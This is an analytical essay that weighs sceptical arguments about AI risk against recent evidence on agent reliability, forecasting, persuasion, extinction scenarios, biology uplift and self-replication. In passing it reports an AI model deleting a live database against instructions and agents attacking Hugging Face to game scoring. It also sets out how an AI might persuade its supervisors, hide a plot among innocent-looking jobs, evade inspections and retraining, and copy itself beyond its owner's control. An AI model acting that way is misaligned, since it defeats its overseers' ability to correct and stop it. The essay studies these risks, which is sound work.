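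Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, rising moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Agents that could solve a task often succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rewording an instruction, such as changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", could change the result, even though the models handled tool failures well. Marcus could fairly cite this sensitivity to wording as a failure to generalise.

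Some of the failings have eased. Recent models estimate their chances of success more accurately on average, but on the general tasks they are no better at identifying which particular answers are wrong. They also break fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare.

The way the team scores consistency affects what the small improvement means. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its score for that task is

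(2p − 1)²

An agent gets a consistency score of 1 on a task if it always solves it or never does. If a better model solves a previously impossible task in four runs out of five, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way so that it would not simply repeat accuracy. But consistency can therefore stay flat even when models fail far less often, and a model partway through learning a task will score lower than one that hasn't started.

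Consistency still matters for a bank or a hospital, but much less for an attacker who can simply try again. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant, since a person checks its work, but unacceptable as a replacement for that person. They mention an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

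The study tested each model on two sets of tasks with one supporting program per set, so it can't show how reliable agents are in general. Newer results are also inconclusive. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its November model correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test on all five attempts. Its score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always fails the same questions, to about 91%, if it is equally likely to fail each question.

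### Two limits that moved

AI could not do long jobs reliably in early 2025, but that limit eased within about a year. The best model METR had tested in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it could complete tasks that take people 15 minutes about 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August. A reader of tdo's posts called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose steepest curve required four hours by the end of the year, because the reader could not see how any model would manage an eightfold increase by then. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the reader may have been right about 2025, but a model reached that level only a few months later.

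This is a sixteenfold rise at the same success rate in about a year. The comparison is imperfect because METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, but when it re-estimated 14 older models on the new tasks, the results mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error. On Ord's original rule, a horizon sixteen times longer means a sixteenth of the failures per minute. The error rate e fell so much that LeCun's formula could be exactly right and still have been little help in predicting what happened by 2026.

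In May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. An agent that succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. Nguyen and Fithian add that equal multiples of the horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

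The tasks in METR's set are also tidier than most work, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can score the result. Gains on them might therefore not carry over to other work, but companies have begun to publish figures from their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By Ord's rule, both increases imply that the horizon nearly doubled in seven months.

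That is about as fast as METR's original trend, and much slower than the four-month doubling METR's chart has shown more recently. The figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and researchers may have given agents different kinds of work as the agents improved. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models efficiently.

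Naam uses the same data, with similar figures from Google, to argue that the well-known charts badly mislead people. He calculates that AI can do real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Test scores would suggest tasks more than thirty times longer. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

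Part of the gap comes from how METR timed its tasks. Its human testers were skilled but new to each problem, and someone who knew the project might have finished up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take one of METR's testers more than two and a half hours. Even with the full tenfold correction, AI would do three or four times worse at real work than the tests imply. Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October. His evidence is a strong reason to doubt that test scores show how well AI would do an employee's job. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI is improving, and OpenAI's own figures show that it is.

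### What a fallen limit proves

When an AI passes a test that someone said it would never pass, that person was wrong about that limit, but how much we can infer about other limits depends on why the AI passed. People build tests around tasks that a computer can score, and companies can train AI on those same tasks by rewarding correct answers. The limits with the most famous tests are therefore likely to be among the first that AI overcomes, and overcoming many of them would not show that it will overcome the rest. In his Seoul talk, Narayanan complained that the public tends to read rising scores as a sign that agents are about to take everyone's job.

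In November 2026, METR tried to look beyond such tasks by testing public models for skills that matter in AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

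This weakness is more likely to last than compounding errors, because reward-based training, which has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, is hard to apply when success has no clear definition or takes years to confirm. Nobody can tell by running a program whether a research direction was worth choosing. Companies could ask one AI to grade another's judgement, but the result on philosophical arguments suggests that AI graders are not good enough yet.

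The reason could still weaken. Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to others, and METR's tests measure models at a single time, so they do not measure how fast judgement is improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in capabilities. That finding concerns one company and the near future, and people at Anthropic still direct the research.

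A sceptic who argues that AI's weak judgement would keep it from threatening humanity has to claim both that its judgement will stay weak and that a catastrophe would require strong judgement. Breaking into a computer system requires little judgement, and an AI can practise it thousands of times. Running a campaign against all of humanity for years would require a great deal, and the AI would have few chances to practise and no measure of its success until the end.

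## Whether AI stays near the human level in forecasting and persuasion

A long campaign against humanity would require an AI to anticipate what governments will do and to win people's help. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to stay near the human level at both. They said so in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

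"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. The prediction is strongest for teams of trained people, especially those with simple automated tools. The paper makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The AI Futures Project quotes this passage and disputes it.

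Carlsmith's argument for existential risk depends on AI becoming better than the best people at skills such as strategy and persuasion. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) says better forecasting should lead to better planning. An AI planning to seize power would need to judge, for instance, whether a government would respond to a cyberattack by shutting down data centres or by blaming a rival country. It would also need to persuade people to do what it couldn't do itself, perhaps starting with the staff who supervise it. If AI only matched trained people at these skills, its opponents could predict its moves about as well as it could predict theirs.

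In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the core of their thesis is an account of how technology and society affect each other, not any particular impact of AI. They could therefore keep the thesis even if both predictions failed, but their case that people can control AI would be weaker.

### Why a perfect forecaster would still be wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor base both predictions on irreducible error, which remains however good the forecaster is because the event is partly random. They think trained people are already close to the best possible performance at forecasting and persuasion, though people are too slow to compete with machines at chess.

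Forecasters often measure their error with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If an event's true probability is p, a forecaster's average score is

p × (1 − p) + (forecast − p)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. A forecaster who says 60% will get an average Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better. A perfect forecaster, who says 70%, will average 0.21, which is only slightly better. That 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the election itself, so more intelligence can't reduce it.

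Nobody knows the true probability of any outcome in a real election, so nobody can say how much of a good forecaster's error is irreducible. The amount also depends on what the forecaster can find out. An election is less uncertain to someone who has seen both parties' private polls, and a machine that reads far more than any person might likewise reduce error that people cannot.

The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible and that forecasting is a good example, but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed as good at forecasting as anyone could be. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified a small group of much more accurate people, called superforecasters, and teams and better ways of combining forecasts then improved on individuals. At each stage, a sceptic could have mistaken the best accuracy so far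 for the limit.

A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This shows how much room there was above ordinary forecasters, but not how much is left above superforecasters. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that AI's progress will answer that question. If people are already near the limit, AI will level off at or slightly above their level. Otherwise it will keep improving.

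### How AI compares with the best forecasters

The best evidence on forecasting comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI explains that the test uses market questions, which come from sites where people bet on or predict events, and dataset questions, which come from databases of things such as share prices and armed conflicts. Nobody knows the answers when the AI makes its forecasts, so it cannot have memorised them.

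AI has been catching up with superforecasters quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in an earlier round the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In April 2026, superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on an index where higher is better, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

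The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters by July. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Its overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The institute says the results fit parity better than outperformance.

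Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI has even matched human forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts come from a single exercise in 2024. The institute has to estimate how the same people would have done on later questions, and it accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. The human score is therefore a median of trained people's forecasts from two years earlier, and it doesn't show what a team with 2026 tools could do. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says the company has invited the leading AI developers to a proper contest and none has accepted. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its objection to the old forecasts is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

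Another weakness of market questions is that entrants can see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 ForecastBench entrants, found that none reliably beat the price they were given and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. A program that copied the price would therefore have looked about as good as the best forecasters, so AI could match the superforecasters on these questions without much judgement of its own.

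This result might also mean that market prices are already nearly as accurate as any forecast can be. But some AI companies have made money by betting against them. The Hindustan Times article reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on $100,000 invested on the prediction market Kalshi. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck may explain much of it. Steady profits across many bets, however, would show that forecasts can be more accurate than the market's prices.

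AI has also done well in open competition. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of other entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The Cup scored entrants on how close their forecasts came to the truth. According to Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, the questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict building data centres and what the price of Brent crude oil would be.

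The Cup was open to anyone, so it did not test AI against a trained team. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches. Metaculus (2026) expected AI to overtake its group of professional forecasters by mid-2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has therefore not failed, because AI has not outperformed superforecasters and nobody has tested it against the kind of team they described. But AI went from clearly worse than superforecasters to roughly equal within about 15 months of the prediction, and it may soon pass them. The prediction also has to exclude human teams that use AI forecasters, since a team that could copy the AI's answers would never fall behind, and the phrase "simple automated tools" seems to exclude them.

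Planning depends less on ordinary forecasting than on conditional forecasting, which is predicting what will happen if somebody takes a certain action. Someone planning to cause a blackout, for example, would need to know how elected leaders would respond, while someone betting on an election only needs to predict who will win. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the article thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and expected it to improve gradually. This gap is more reassuring than the results on ordinary questions, though there is no sign that it is permanent.

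Human-level forecasting would also matter more in a machine than in a person. The *Tetlock Among the Machines* post estimates that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week. Irreducible error limits how accurate a forecast can be, but not how many plans a machine can evaluate. Defenders could use the same forecasters to look for the attacks most likely to succeed.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

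AI already has a clear lead over trained people in one kind of persuasion, text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved opinion than the control conversation did.

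| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
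| AI models | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics they thought they could argue best, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. Coaching let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards, but their own scores improved so little that the change could be due to chance. Of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments, none was reliably more persuasive than AI.

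Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

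Persuasion by text therefore looks more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, because human slowness is a serious handicap in both. Trained people fell far short of what a persuader could achieve. But the experiment with slower messages provides no evidence that AI understands people better than a good debater does. AI's lead might shrink in a phone call, where nobody can take in 294 words at once. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested only text conversations between strangers, and a doctor or an old friend might do much better.

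In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. Their firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

### Whether people would act against their own interest

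The donation experiment comes closest to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because people who donate lose money. They had already objected to this kind of evidence in their essay. In a passage that oliviahelens quotes, they discuss an earlier study in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and say that people often donate voluntarily. Someone who likes the charity may be glad to have given, and losing £1 hardly matters to most people. By their standard, then, the experiment doesn't show AI persuading people to act against their own interest.

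A fair test of AI persuasion would try to persuade people to accept a harm they would refuse if they understood it, such as giving a thief their password or taking out a ruinous loan. It would also compare the AI with trained human persuaders. Researchers could safely use made-up passwords and loans, but they could hardly let anyone suffer a serious loss.

oliviahelens thinks the prediction is already failing. She cites suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged to try to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. These cases are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't compare AI with trained people. Cult leaders and confidence tricksters have also led people to ruin. The prediction about persuasion has therefore not yet been tested, although the argument behind it, that people are already close to the limit, has failed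 for persuasion by text.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, between about four and ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance but not this follow-up, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

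The fading of persuasion's effects would be a serious problem for an AI that needed millions of people to stay loyal for years, but it would matter much less to one that needed a single technician to approve one request. The AI also might not have to persuade anyone to act against their own interest. It could pay the technician, or falsely claim that the request would stop an attack, and approving it would seem sensible to the technician. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could therefore be correct and still offer little protection.

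Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, and that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger. This makes it harder for AI to influence a whole population, but it does little to protect the people who supervise AI, because reading what it writes is part of their job.

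## Whether an AI without hands or factories could destroy or subjugate humanity

An AI that talks a technician into approving a request still needs people to run the power stations that supply its data centre, repair the cooling and replace worn-out chips. Mueller used this dependence to argue that intelligence does not bring physical power. In a stronger version of the argument, the AI has a weapon that could kill everyone, but using it would also kill the people who keep the AI running.

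If a tenth of a data centre's remaining chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in less than seven years. The electricity would probably fail much sooner, since storms would bring down power lines that nobody would repair. An AI could have people install solar panels and store spare parts in advance, but the parts would run out. Making more would require mines, refineries and chip factories that work without people.

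The argument has two parts. The first is that an AI that depends on people could not finish killing them, because it would stop working partway through. The second is that an AI that wanted to keep running would have no reason to start. An objection to the second claim may not refute the first.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examined whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lead author Michael Vermeer writes that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They did not count a disaster as extinction if it left enough people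 to revive the species, and they thought a few thousand might be enough.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* describes three ways the RAND team considered that AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a part in nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive leaders with false messages or sensor data, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's warheads, about 12,000, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

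Engineered disease worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought deliberate design might push the death rate closer to 100%. But some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them while the infrastructure it ran on was shutting down. Its dependence on that infrastructure matters here because the AI could stop running before it had killed everyone. Vermeer's article calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The report is more cautious in the passages that The Sociable quotes, where the team could not tell whether extinction was likely but would not rule it out.

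In the third scenario, somebody deliberately heats the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could leave nowhere habitable. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible counterexample to its own hypothesis, although it could not say how AI would be instrumental. An AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide the purpose. Making 300 million tonnes over 20 years, for example, would mean making 15 million tonnes a year, and the gas would build up in air that scientists anywhere can sample.

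From these scenarios, the team drew up four things an AI would need:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer says an AI that lacked even one of them would fail, but that somebody might plausibly build one with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes shutting down AI development to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe, because people care a great deal about the benefits. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent gases and watch more closely for pandemics, steps that would help whether or not AI caused the disaster. He also supports research on AI safety.

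RAND examined three scenarios, which could not prove its hypothesis because an AI might use some other method or combine several. One convincing scenario would refute it. RAND accepts that a disease would not have to kill nearly everyone if nuclear weapons then struck the survivors, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The study also leaves out much of what people fear from AI. If 10,000 people survived near the poles and their descendants never rebuilt civilisation, RAND would not count that as extinction, but it would be an existential catastrophe by the definition Sienicki and Sienicki use.

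### Control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory answered RAND the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It points out that people who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after about 1,150 people died in the city, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted, including causing human extinction.

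The example leaves out the German army, which had already invaded. The Dutch surrendered to an enemy that could bomb other cities and had soldiers on the ground to enforce its orders. An AI would need a substitute for those soldiers. The Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges, hire people, and spread stories that weakened resistance. One reader of the post still wanted a concrete example of how an AI would kill everyone, which is reasonable because a single good example would settle the question that RAND asked.

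Hiring people makes secrecy harder. If an AI employs 500 people on a plot, and each has an independent 1% chance of realising what is going on and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. But people who deliver parcels or rent out a warehouse may have no reason to suspect anything. If each person's chance is only 0.01%, the chance that anyone reports the plot falls to about 5%. An AI that could split a plan into innocent-looking jobs would therefore be much less likely to be discovered than one that had to recruit conspirators.

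An AI without hands could hire people to start a catastrophe, but if the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to repair the power lines the AI needs. An AI that wanted to control humanity would not face this obstacle, because it could keep people alive to work for it. Its dependence on them would not be a reason to leave them in charge, just as slave owners depended on the people they enslaved and still denied them freedom.

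*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control without mentioning extinction. People might also lose control without any attack. According to *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues (2025) think a sudden takeover is less likely than a gradual loss of human influence, much like the one Sienicki and Sienicki describe. In that case, people and the AI would depend on each other. Engineers could still cut the power to a data centre, but they would hesitate if the AI running there also paid their wages and organised their food supply.

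According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. None of these abilities necessarily requires a robot. RAND has described a scenario in which an AI controls water and power supplies as well as robots and drones. Computers already run much of the equipment in water and power systems, so the machinery exists and the remaining barrier is access to it.

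### Whether dependence would deter an AI

The risk of losing its electricity would deter an AI from attacking humanity only if it planned far enough ahead and wanted something that required it to keep running. A system whose task ends on Friday, for example, would have no reason to protect its power supply for Saturday. An AI might also misjudge its situation, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they misunderstood how OpenAI was scoring them. A sceptic who believes that AI has no aims of its own cannot consistently argue that a wish to survive would restrain it.

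RAND's team concluded that none of the extinction scenarios it studied could happen by accident, which offers some reassurance. An AI too short-sighted to plan for its power supply would probably not hide a chemical industry for decades or search for survivors either. It could cause a terrible disaster, but people might recover. The danger is greater if a person who wants to end humanity, and does not expect to outlive it, uses a highly capable AI to plan it. Neither the person nor the AI would then have any reason to protect the power stations.

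An AI that planned ahead could wait until robots had replaced the workers it needed. People would build the robots anyway, because robots are useful. But waiting would be risky, because companies often replace their models, and an AI with a secret plan would have to get through every inspection and round of retraining in the meantime. If it expected its owners to replace it next year, it might have to choose between acting with little chance of success and never acting.

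### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Making a biological weapon takes practical skill as well as information. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how far AI could help beginners acquire that skill. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though with a type of virus used in gene therapy.

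The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They provided an equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Those with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that companies add to block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

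The main question was how many people would complete all three of the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial found no sign that AI helped people finish. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. Almost 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

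The participants' experience may explain why good answers did not produce better results. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

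So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners the skills of virologists, but it is consistent with a modest benefit.

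The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. But they also could not ask an expert for help or work longer than eight weeks, which made it harder. Participants also had no access to GPT-5 until August, and much stronger models have come out since. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that leading AI could do. They also expect people with training to get more out of AI, because those people know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer.

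### Better at advice than at results

AI has helped beginners much more when researchers tested them on paper or on a screen. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to plan a laboratory procedure, and compared those who used AI with those who had only the internet. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that AI multiplied the odds of writing a workable plan by 4.7. If 20% had succeeded with the internet alone, for example, about 54% would have succeeded with AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet.

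The institute has also found that the best models score almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about failed experiments. It says that beginners in its own laboratory studies succeeded at hard tasks with AI's help, and that those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success, and the institute had not published enough detail about its studies to explain the difference. The September review also cites evidence that current models can guide a user accurately through recreating a dangerous virus. Participants in the 2025 trial lacked accurate guidance, among other things, so newer models might produce a different result.

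The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that Reflection, an AI company, ran before releasing its Beam model. Beginners planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with the help of either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, and Reflection checked the plans for 14 elements that a successful plan would need. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was small, that one participant's result was far out of line, and that the findings were not statistically significant. It still concludes that neither model gives beginners material help, which the evidence does not support, because a trial too small to detect a difference cannot show that there is none. Reflection had begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

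Companies also try to stop their models from giving dangerous help. AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, but in biology this was getting harder. Finding a method that worked took an expert 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Safeguards offer much less protection when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because users can easily remove its refusals and switch off any monitoring.

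### Whether an AI could copy itself to safety

An AI that could copy itself onto other computers would be harder to switch off. To copy itself, it would have to get money, computing power and its own files, install the files elsewhere and keep the copies running. AISI tests these skills separately. On 11 of its tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

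UK AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed at replicating themselves in the real world. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and had trouble installing copies and keeping them running. A real attempt would have to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. If an AI had a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The researchers ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services, such as payment companies, where they could. The institute regards failure on the tests as good evidence that a model cannot replicate on its own, but does not treat success on all of them as proof that it can. As of the report, it had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously.

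An AI that copied itself out of its owner's control would still run on somebody's computers and use somebody's electricity, and it would need money to rent more. People could switch off the machines one by one if they could find them, or shut down whole data centres if they could not. Shutting down data centres would do serious harm if hospitals and banks used them too. Self-replication could therefore make control much harder to regain, even though the AI would depend on people as much as before.

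### Robots and what is hard in principle

Some physical limits on AI could ease even if AI became no more intelligent. In an automated laboratory, robots carry out experiments, so a user has to do less of the manual work that defeated most of the beginners in the 2025 trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists AI's ability to operate such laboratories as a concern, and Hong and colleagues say that their results may not apply once AI works with tools that automate laboratory work. A company that owns an automated laboratory could still check its customers and refuse suspicious orders. Protection would then depend on the company's rules, and if the company is careless, those are easier to get around than a lack of skill.

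General-purpose robots could give an AI more direct physical power. RAND has warned that once millions of robots are in use, a software update might give control of them to an adversary that uses AI. It expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if people apply them properly. But robots could attack people without being able to do all the work that people do. A drone needs to work only for the length of an attack, whereas a machine that maintains the power grid has to work for years and handle unexpected faults.

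Some obstacles that hold today could be removed. Geist, a speaker on a panel reported by The Debrief, said that today's nuclear weapons probably could not cause human extinction, but that a country could plausibly build an arsenal that would if it really wanted to. RAND's finding about nuclear war therefore depends partly on how many weapons countries have chosen to build.

AI depends on people because no country has a power grid or chip industry that runs without human workers. People do this work with ordinary hands and brains, so no law of physics prevents machines from doing it. In practice, though, the machines would have to do nearly everything, including repairing one another. Even if robots could do 99% of the jobs in a chip factory, production without people would stop once one of the remaining jobs had to be done.

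Even a superintelligence would need years to build a complete robot economy, because mines and factories take time to construct. People would see it happening and should have a chance to object. But they might not recognise the danger, because companies would replace workers with robots one job at a time and make money at each step.

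## Whether people will keep AI in the role of a tool

The potential savings from replacing workers with robots also give companies a reason to let AI act without asking for approval. Some limits on AI last only as long as people maintain them. For example, if a company's rule is that its AI agent may pay only known suppliers, it can remove that rule in a minute, without any advance in technology, and it will be tempted to if a clerk takes two days to approve each new supplier.

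Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that such temptations would defeat Karnofsky's proposal for machines that only give advice. Customers want results rather than advice. As Yudkowsky had pointed out, software that acts on its own also avoids waiting for a person, and the wait matters more as machines get faster. If an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person takes one minute to approve it, removing the person saves 10% of the time. If a better AI does its part in one minute, removing the person saves half.

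### Why agents might outcompete tools

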